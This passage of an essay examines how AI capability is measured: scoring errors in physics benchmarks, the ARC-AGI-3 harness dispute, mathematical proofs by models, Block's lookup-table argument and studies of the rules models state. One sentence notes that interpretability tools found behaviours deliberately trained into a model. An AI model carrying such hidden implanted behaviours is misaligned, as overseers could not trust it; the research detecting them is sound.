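| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

In one PHYBench problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth, of weight P, rests on top of them. A model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6). The answer key had √6P/18, which is equal, but the scoring program compared how the two expressions were written and gave no marks.

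A corrected score can rise simply because questions were removed. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. The number of right answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the whole rise comes from the smaller total. The auditors had also checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so any faulty question it happened to get right stayed in. CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, provides clearer evidence because the auditors repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one. The model's score on it rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

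### The ARC-AGI-3 harness dispute

A sound test can still give a model too low a score if the harness stops the model from using abilities it has. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that this had happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI's models reason in private messages before they reply, and ChatGPT keeps those messages as a conversation continues. ARC Prize's harness deleted them after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest part.

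OpenAI reran the 25 public games with the same model but made two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning, and it used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history instead of losing the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September both in its Standard harness and in the Provider Adapter, which includes these two features. ARC Prize published the score of each run on the semi-private games and its cost, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

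| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

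In the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly changed the score. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences may be chance. In the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. That may be because the Standard harness carries forward the model's replies but not its private reasoning, and a model that can't reason privately has to put more into its replies.

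If the "none" setting in the bottom row switches off private reasoning altogether, as it did for GPT-5.4 in Jiang and Zhai's tests, then the adapter had no reasoning to preserve. The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would have to come from better handling of the history.

ARC Prize uses a plain harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of whoever wrote the software around it. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. The people it tested had no instructions or tools. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with strategies that helped only on games they suited. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game.

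OpenAI argues that its two settings contain no strategy for the games, that any developer can switch them on, and that they match how people use its models. On this view, the Standard harness tests a product that hardly anyone uses. OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra later confirmed that the settings had a large effect.

François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted much of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to all users. He concedes that companies with different settings may not compete on equal terms, but considers this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

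The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game. A person at the test centre remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, but in the Standard harness a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. Astra was rather good at taking these notes, and invented a shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving parts of a mechanism. But a low score in this harness could result from poor note-taking as easily as from poor reasoning.

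The Standard harness still helps show how much a model depends on support from its maker, which varies between companies. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. In ARC Prize's list of best results, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8% without its adapter. Which model is best at these games therefore depends on the kind of memory the models use.

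Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom-made software is harder to apply to harnesses with tools. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a computer program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99%, partly because the researchers replayed any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The models still had to discover how each game worked, but people had told them to approach the task like physicists.

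Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a setup with less guidance. Claude Opus 5 could search a log of its past moves and write and run its own programs, and it produced 734 scripts over 25 games. The company compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the official score is for the semi-private games, so the setup may not account for the whole difference. The human testers couldn't run code either. Even so, Opus 5 could win with a log and a programming language, so its earlier failures weren't due to an inability to make sense of the grids.

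### Problems that nobody had solved

Contamination and near-copies support the general charge that language models only recall and recombine what people have written. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested a strong form of this charge with descriptions of invented languages. The rules were so unusual that familiar word patterns often pointed to the wrong answer, and the models saw no examples. The output of even fairly old models, such as GPT-4o, shifted in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Others were badly wrong, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that the models can follow the meaning of an instruction under some conditions.

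Open mathematical problems are a much harder test, because a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem nobody had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that every network that stays connected when any one link is cut contains a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Ansari and colleagues cite further results from 2026, including the disproof of a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers.

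These results avoid several of the problems with benchmarks. There was no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. A shortcut that produces something resembling a proof doesn't help, because mathematicians or a proof-checking program will find the gap. On the unit distance problem, a model that repeated the literature would more likely have supported Erdős's conjecture than refuted it. The systems that solved these problems can therefore do more than reproduce answers from their training data.

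The AI systems that produced new proofs drew on the vast stock of methods in the mathematical literature, and a new proof may combine known methods in a way nobody had tried. Human mathematicians also work this way, so relying on earlier work is hardly a reason to deny that the systems have mathematical ability. But it matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the proofs don't show how much a system could do in a field where it started with little knowledge.

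Solved problems are also hard to convert into a success rate. A benchmark counts failures, but companies announce the conjectures their systems settle and rarely list the ones they failed to settle. Ten proofs in twelve attempts would suggest more ability than ten in ten thousand. A proof may not be the model's work alone, either. Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and a company may run many copies of a model in an elaborate harness.

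The proofs don't show how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI reasoning works only where a model has enough knowledge of the field and its answers can be checked exactly during training. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, so the proofs are compatible with this view. The paper also says that human reasoning, unlike AI reasoning, doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. That is an exaggeration, since people without training in mathematics don't prove famous conjectures.

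Ansari and colleagues took the kind of AI agents that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures and tested them on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made considerably less progress and didn't fully solve any of them. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had scored close to 90% on most of the corrected physics benchmarks, so it evidently knew a good deal of physics. Perhaps solving these problems requires a physicist to judge which assumptions are reasonable, and no program can check that judgment. Or the chosen problems may have been harder. A handful of problems can't settle this, and Ansari and colleagues cite other teams that obtained new results in theoretical physics with AI's help.

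According to Faisal, ARC Prize believes that the proofs and its games require the same abilities: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit this view well, because it solved a conjecture that had been open for decades but scored only 38.3% on the public games with its memory intact. ARC Prize also says that the mathematical successes came from working exhaustively through problems that people had already stated precisely. It is designing its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, to test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas.

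## Whether it matters how the answer was reached

A model that has memorised the answers to a test can get the same score as one that works them out. Most people would credit only the second with ability. They may think that memorised answers won't help on the next test, or that looking up an answer isn't thinking, however well it works. Philosophers have argued about these two separate reasons for decades, mostly using typed conversation as the test.

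### Judging by conversation alone

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game, now known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, programs had come nowhere near that standard at the end of the century. Language models have since made fluent typed conversation routine.

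Turing liked the game because a judge can raise almost any subject and a machine's looks and voice don't count. He compared it to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His example is a conversation in which a machine gives answers that a recording of a sonnet couldn't. The machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

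Turing accepted that a machine could think and still fail his imitation game, because it might think so differently from a person that judges would spot it at once. He claimed only that this worry wouldn't matter if a machine did play the game well.

### Block's lookup table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that could answer the examiner's follow-up questions without any intelligence. He first improves Turing's criterion, because human judges can be prejudiced against a machine with an odd style, and they can be gullible. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately with ELIZA, the chatbot he had written. Block's version of the criterion therefore drops the judge and defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

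He then imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the time are both limited. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. It repeats this for the whole hour.

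Block's argument then runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, everything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The table machine has that capacity, at least for an hour.
3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just that capacity.
5. The machine's replies are as good as an intelligent person's, and it falls short only in how it produces them. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it.

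The argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine isn't intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. One might object that engineers are responsible for everything any machine does. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have theirs even though their parents raised them. This distinction matters for language models, which can reply to remarks that nobody prepared an answer for.

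### How big the table would be

Block cites an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He assumes that 10^15 of them make sense, a number he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations.

A smaller machine would store just one reply to each series of remarks the judge could make. It would still need 10^15 replies for the judge's first remark, 10^30 for the second, and 10^90 for the sixth. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table that stored one reply per atom could not cover six remarks.

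Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, reached a similar result without guessing how many sentences make sense. English carries about five bits of information per word, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. To be safe, he raised an estimate of how many bits the universe can hold from 10^120 to 10^200. Even a table of that size would cover only conversations of about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

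The limit is lower if the machine has to reply in time, because signals can't travel faster than light and so the table can't be spread across the universe. Shieber's (2014) calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* put the maximum at about 27 seconds, even if every smallest meaningful unit of space held one bit. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. By the same formula, a table of about a billion bits, the storage Turing had imagined for a computer, would last less than two seconds.

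### What the size of the table proves

In 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's test as "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" (quoted in Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). He had already challenged Block on the size of the lookup table. Block reports Dennett's view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the task, a condition the table machine fails.

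Block replied that the machine needed only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, a single paper clip would refute the definition. He also argued that Dennett had conceded the main point, since a limit on resources is a condition on how the machine works inside.

Shieber grants that Block is right in principle but thinks this makes little practical difference. No physical object can hold the table, so anything that passes a test of a minute or more must produce its replies in some other way. The judge can therefore learn something about the process from the conversation alone. In *Turing's Brainchild*, a later commentary, Dennett says Turing's proposal is better seen as scientific than as behaviourist. Whatever thinking is, it should have effects we can observe. On that reading, an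 imaginary counterexample does little to weaken the test as evidence, just as a fingerprint match is good evidence of who held a glass even though two people could conceivably have the same prints.

So the table refutes a definition of intelligence, but passing the test can still be evidence of intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on what could pass without thinking, and a complete table is only the most extreme example. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest store of prepared conversations with some tricks like ELIZA's. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because real people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

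Shieber's statistical argument could be used to expose such a hybrid. Suppose a system can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible series of remarks. If a tester draws 1,000 of them at random, the chance that the system responds sensibly to more than three-quarters is less than 1 in 10^27. But human judges don't choose their remarks at random. They tend to ask familiar kinds of questions, which a designer can prepare for. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument and leaves open whether another argument against the test might succeed.

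The size argument is even weaker for a benchmark. A lookup table for a fixed test with 1,000 questions needs only 1,000 entries. An ARC-AGI-3 game is more like a conversation, since each move changes what the player sees next, but its mechanics are deterministic. If a game always starts the same way, a short list of winning moves is enough to beat it. ARC Prize prevents this by keeping the games secret, but if the games leaked, a lookup table that beats them would be physically possible.

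### Could the table be intelligent after all?

A bolder reply to Block is that the table machine would be intelligent. Shieber explains the appeal of this view by comparing two ways of thinking about intelligence. Some people think it is like a cold. A boy can cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because having one depends on a hidden germ. Others think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If someone has chatted with you in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say they are only pretending to be fluent. If intelligence is like fluency, Block's machine is intelligent regardless of how it works inside.

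Block considers the complaint that he has merely redefined "intelligent". He answers with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Once we know this, we stop thinking he is a genius. Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

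The story is weaker support than it seems. Jones's method wouldn't work against a single opponent, so we can infer from it that he would do badly in other games. The table machine has no such weakness during its hour, because Block stipulates that it can handle anything the judge types. A person could therefore agree about Jones and still think the machine is intelligent.

Block gives a better case in a footnote, where he supposes that the table came into existence by a cosmic accident, so the machine can't be echoing the intelligence of any programmers. He still considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is too simple, though he admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing would have to include.

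Most people probably share Block's verdict that the machine is stupid, but they may have a bad reason for it. Every lookup table they have encountered fails when a question isn't in it. That experience is hard to set aside when imagining a table that never fails, so some of the feeling that the machine is stupid may come from expecting it to fail soon. Even Block's table would run out of answers after an hour. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

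### Two claims about the process

Arguments about how AI systems reach their answers often fail to distinguish two claims. The definitional claim, which Block calls psychologism, is that the process is part of what intelligence is, so two systems could respond identically in every possible situation and only one of them be intelligent. The more modest predictive claim is that the process matters because we can use it to predict how a system will do on tasks nobody has tried yet. On this view, if we already knew how the system would do on all of those tasks, we would have no further reason to examine the process.

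The story of Clever Hans, a German horse, supports the predictive claim. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts how Hans answered questions in arithmetic and music by tapping his hoof. Hans could perform without his trainer, so the trainer wasn't cheating, and an official study in 1904 found the abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping. Anyone who knew this could predict that he would fail in situations Pfungst never tried, such as answering questions through a closed door.

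Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a similar test on language models. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" They altered the puzzles by shuffling the alphabet or replacing its letters with symbols, and told the test-takers the new order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. These models are old, and newer ones may well solve the altered puzzles. Still, the original scores were a poor guide to how those models would perform after a small change.

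Pfungst, like Mitchell and Lewis, learned about a system's process, or at least its limits, by giving the system new tasks rather than looking inside it. For assessing the predictive claim, this works as well as looking inside, and sometimes better. Knowledge of the process is most useful where testing isn't practical, because the range of tasks is too wide or the consequences of a failure would be too serious.

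Experiments of this kind cannot establish the definitional claim, because they find differences in behaviour and the claim is about systems whose behaviour never differs. The evidence for it consists of imagined cases and our judgements about them. Research on the inner workings of models can bear on it, but only for someone who already has a view about which processes count as thinking. Suppose researchers found that a model solves puzzles by generating millions of candidate rules and discarding those that don't fit. Someone who accepts the definitional claim might say that this is too mechanical to be reasoning, while someone who accepts only the predictive claim would want to know whether the method also works on unfamiliar puzzles.

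Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which doesn't fit neatly with either claim. Under this definition, judging a system's intelligence requires taking into account its prior knowledge and practice as well as its present performance, but the definition doesn't specify a mechanism.

The usual complaints about benchmark scores assume only that a score should predict how a system will do on other items. A leaked answer or a shortcut makes a score misleading because the system will do worse when the items change. A reader can accept this without deciding whether Ned Block's hypothetical Aunt Bertha machine, which converses by looking up stored replies, is intelligent.

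### Solutions unlike ours

Even if the process matters, a system may solve a problem in a way that no person would, and its solution may be just as general as the human one. Millière and Rathkopf have criticised AI research for this sort of human-centred bias, in which a process counts only if it resembles ours.

Block is the best-known defender of the view that process matters, but he doesn't think the process has to be like ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of process, looking everything up, but doesn't require any particular process in its place.

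Testing a model on altered benchmark items can show whether it relies on shortcuts, and also whether an unfamiliar way of solving the items is general.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models simple puzzles in the style of ARC and asked them to state the rule they had found. Some rules fitted all the examples but were not what the designers had in mind. In one puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. The models received the colours as code numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to sort the values that occur least often and return the second smallest, which also produced the right answer.

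The flaw in Claude's rule is that its success depends on which number stands for which colour, and the designers chose those numbers arbitrarily. Suppose the grid is a single row with the colours 3, 5 and 8. The middle colour is 5, which is also the second smallest number. If the order changes to 5, 3, 8, the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule also fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

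Other unintended rules could still work after such changes. A program might remove the top and bottom objects by calculating the average row number of each connected shape and deleting the shapes with the highest and lowest averages. Few people would describe the task that way, but for most grids the method works whatever the colours, sizes or number of objects. Rating this method less intelligent than "remove the top one and the bottom one" would show the bias that Millière and Rathkopf object to.

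The comparison with people also needs care, because people saw coloured pictures and so couldn't have used the code numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the puzzles as numbers would rely on the same patterns. They don't call the unintended rules incorrect, and they accept that non-human reasoning can be an advantage, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. Their other reason for wanting a model to use human concepts is that people can then follow its explanations. That is a good reason when people and models have to work together, but it doesn't affect how general a solution is.

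A pocket calculator is a clearer case of a process that is unlike ours but fully general within its range. It adds in binary, with circuits that pass a carry from one digit to the next. Turing expected the speed and accuracy of machines at arithmetic to reveal them in his imitation game, so he thought a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose. In his sample conversation, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. A test that counted this mistake in the witness's favour would measure resemblance to people rather than skill at arithmetic.

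The calculator is also very different from Block's table. A table of all the sums of two numbers with up to five digits would need 10 billion entries, and allowing a sixth digit in each number would multiply that by a hundred. An adding circuit would need only one more copy of the same small part to handle the sixth digit. The circuit is compact because it uses a rule that holds for numbers of any length, which is also why we can trust it with sums nobody has checked.

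The calculator can do arithmetic, and it would be chauvinist to deny that. But it is not chauvinist to deny that the calculator is intelligent, because arithmetic is all it can do and its engineers built that skill into it, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess. Expecting it to have the other abilities that people who add well usually have would be a human-centred mistake.

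## How researchers examine the way a system solves a task

Nobody designed the method that a language model uses to solve a puzzle, so researchers have to infer it. They can ask the model what rule it used, change the task and see how the answers differ, measure activity inside the network, or read what the model writes while it works.

### Asking for the rule

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC, a benchmark of ARC-style puzzles meant to be fairly easy for people. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". For each puzzle, the models had to return an answer grid and a written rule. In an earlier study, people had solved the same puzzles as coloured pictures and written down their own rules.

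The team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. The puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects produced an example of each:

- **Intended:** Claude's rule was to delete the highest and lowest coloured regions and keep the rest.
- **Unintended:** Gemini's sorting by size and colour number fitted all the examples but ignored position.
- **Incorrect:** o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which didn't fit all the examples.

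When given the grids as numbers, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73%. When the models got pictures instead of numbers, none of them solved more than 6%.

The team classified rules from runs in which the models could also write and run Python code. These are the rules behind the correct answers, with the models reading numbers:

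| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

In these runs o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than people did, but it gave both the right grid and the intended rule on only about 55%. People did both on at least 54%, and that figure would be about 67% if the rules that nobody could classify matched the intended rule as often as the others did.

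When the puzzles were shown as images, the models understood more than their scores reflected. Even with Python, o3 produced the right grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini produced the right grid for 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so a model could state the right rule and still fail the puzzle by drawing a grid one row short. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text and understated it on images.

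The conclusion about text depends on treating an unintended rule as a sign of weaker ability, which isn't always fair, because some of these rules are reasonable substitutes for the intended ones. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. It is less general than the intended rule because it would fail if the top shape were a hollow frame.

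A stated rule may also differ from the method that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that over 90% of the grids followed from the model's stated rule, even when both were wrong, so the rules were probably related to the answers. But a model could find the grid in some other way and then write a rule that describes it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell, who worked on the study, calls stated rules only a first approximation to the mechanism.

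The models' rules also often changed between runs. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, so one run is poor evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may give the intended rules more often.

### Using a rule in different ways

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more than state it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to:

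- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

Under ordinary scoring, the models solved 63% to 89% of the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, but they passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 puzzles that the team made for the study, no model passed all five tests on more than 8%. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, but it passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, whose ordinary score was almost ten points higher.

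Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, will pass all five only 44% of the time. To see whether the variety of the tests mattered, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of a single test. Much of the failure on these puzzles was therefore ordinary unreliability, and a smaller part came from having to use the rule in a new way.

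*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. This is less serious than it sounds, because each test took place in a new conversation, so a model couldn't consult the program it had written earlier and had to work out the rule again. A person who had just written the rule down would still remember it. The study doesn't report how people do on the five tests, so it is hard to say how much consistency to expect.

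### Changing the task

Psychologists who study animals and babies can't ask their subjects what rule they are following, so they change the situation instead. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. Pfungst couldn't suppress his own expressions even when he tried, so an honest questioner could give Hans the answer without realizing it.

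Mitchell draws six principles for AI research from this tradition. Researchers should watch for their tendency to see human traits in machines, and use control experiments to test other explanations of a result. They should vary the test items, investigate what mechanism produced the answers, and distinguish performance from competence. They should also study failures and publish negative results.

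She illustrates how hard this can be with a 2007 experiment on whether babies prefer helpful characters. The babies watched a wooden circle with eyes fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers ran control experiments to check that the babies didn't just like upward movement.

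In 2012 another team noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the helping scene. When they added a bounce to both scenes, the babies had no preference. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have obscured what the circle was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The first team had been careful, but a control experiment can rule out only the explanations someone has thought of.

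The same problem arises with language models. Beger and colleagues replaced ARC's colour digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits in training. That is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for the model to process, regardless of its training data. Reassigning the digits to different colours would help to separate these explanations, because the grids would still consist of digits.

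Researchers can also keep a puzzle's rule and change only the grid. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles based on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

This pattern probably arose because the model had mastered some rules and had only partial versions of others. Random errors can't explain it, because a model with an equal chance of failing on every grid would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. A benchmark with one test grid per puzzle would often give full credit for a partial rule.

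Researchers can also explain a single mistake by varying the task. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The calculation was the same in both versions, so the original names must have caused the mistake.

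An AI agent found this explanation by trying different edits to the prompt, which cost one or two dollars per investigation. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it works only if the agent thinks of the right edit. If an edit changes several things at once, the cause remains unclear.

### Looking inside the network

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. Mondorf and colleagues recorded these numbers after a model had read all three examples of a puzzle, when it had enough information to work out the rule. They repeated this with eight sets of examples for each puzzle and averaged the results. This let them measure how similarly the model represented any two puzzles.

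Suppose one puzzle turns the objects inside a box green, a second also recolours objects, and a third moves them. If the model groups puzzles by operation, its internal representation of the first should usually be closer to that of the second than to that of the third. In Qwen3.5-27B, this happened in up to 73.4% of such comparisons, with the peak in the 39th layer, compared with 50% expected by chance. For puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure at that layer was 64.5%. The early layers mainly grouped puzzles by the layout of their grids.

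Puzzles with the same operation may simply look alike, so the team repeated the comparison using only puzzles that look similar. The figure for operations fell by less than two points, to 71.6%. The model therefore seems to represent what happens to the objects more strongly than the ideas the test's designers had in mind.

This doesn't necessarily make the model's grouping worse or less human. The study didn't ask people to sort the puzzles by similarity, and some might also have put all the recolouring puzzles together. The two sets of labels also overlap, since half of the 16 concepts, including "extend to boundary", are operations. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that a network can contain information that doesn't influence its answers. They propose shifting a puzzle's representation towards another group to see whether the model then carries out that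 group's operation.

Even when researchers can read a model's internal activity, they may not learn why it gave an answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that describe this activity in words. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked it to predict whether an edit would change that model's behaviour. It did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. In earlier experiments, similar tools had helped to find unusual behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so such tools may be better at finding implanted behaviours than at explaining ordinary mistakes.

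### The same output from different networks

Block's table machine was imaginary, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two real networks that behave alike but work differently. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of a point as input and giving that point's colour as output, so the finished picture shows everything the network can do.

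The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. The site then made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures. After many generations, one network produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to copy this picture, and its skull looks the same. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors.

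In the bred network, the same circuitry produces most of the left and right sides of the skull, and the symmetry appears in the early layers. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing the strength of a single connection in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the copy produced meaningless distortions.

The two networks give matching colours at every point, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Kumar and colleagues argue that the difference matters when a network has to learn something new. A network that represents symmetry once can change both sides of a face together, while one that stores the sides separately must change each one. This fits the predictive claim about process, but concerns what a system could learn rather than the answers it gives now. These experiments only changed single connections,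 which isn't the same as learning, so they don't show that the bred network would learn faster.

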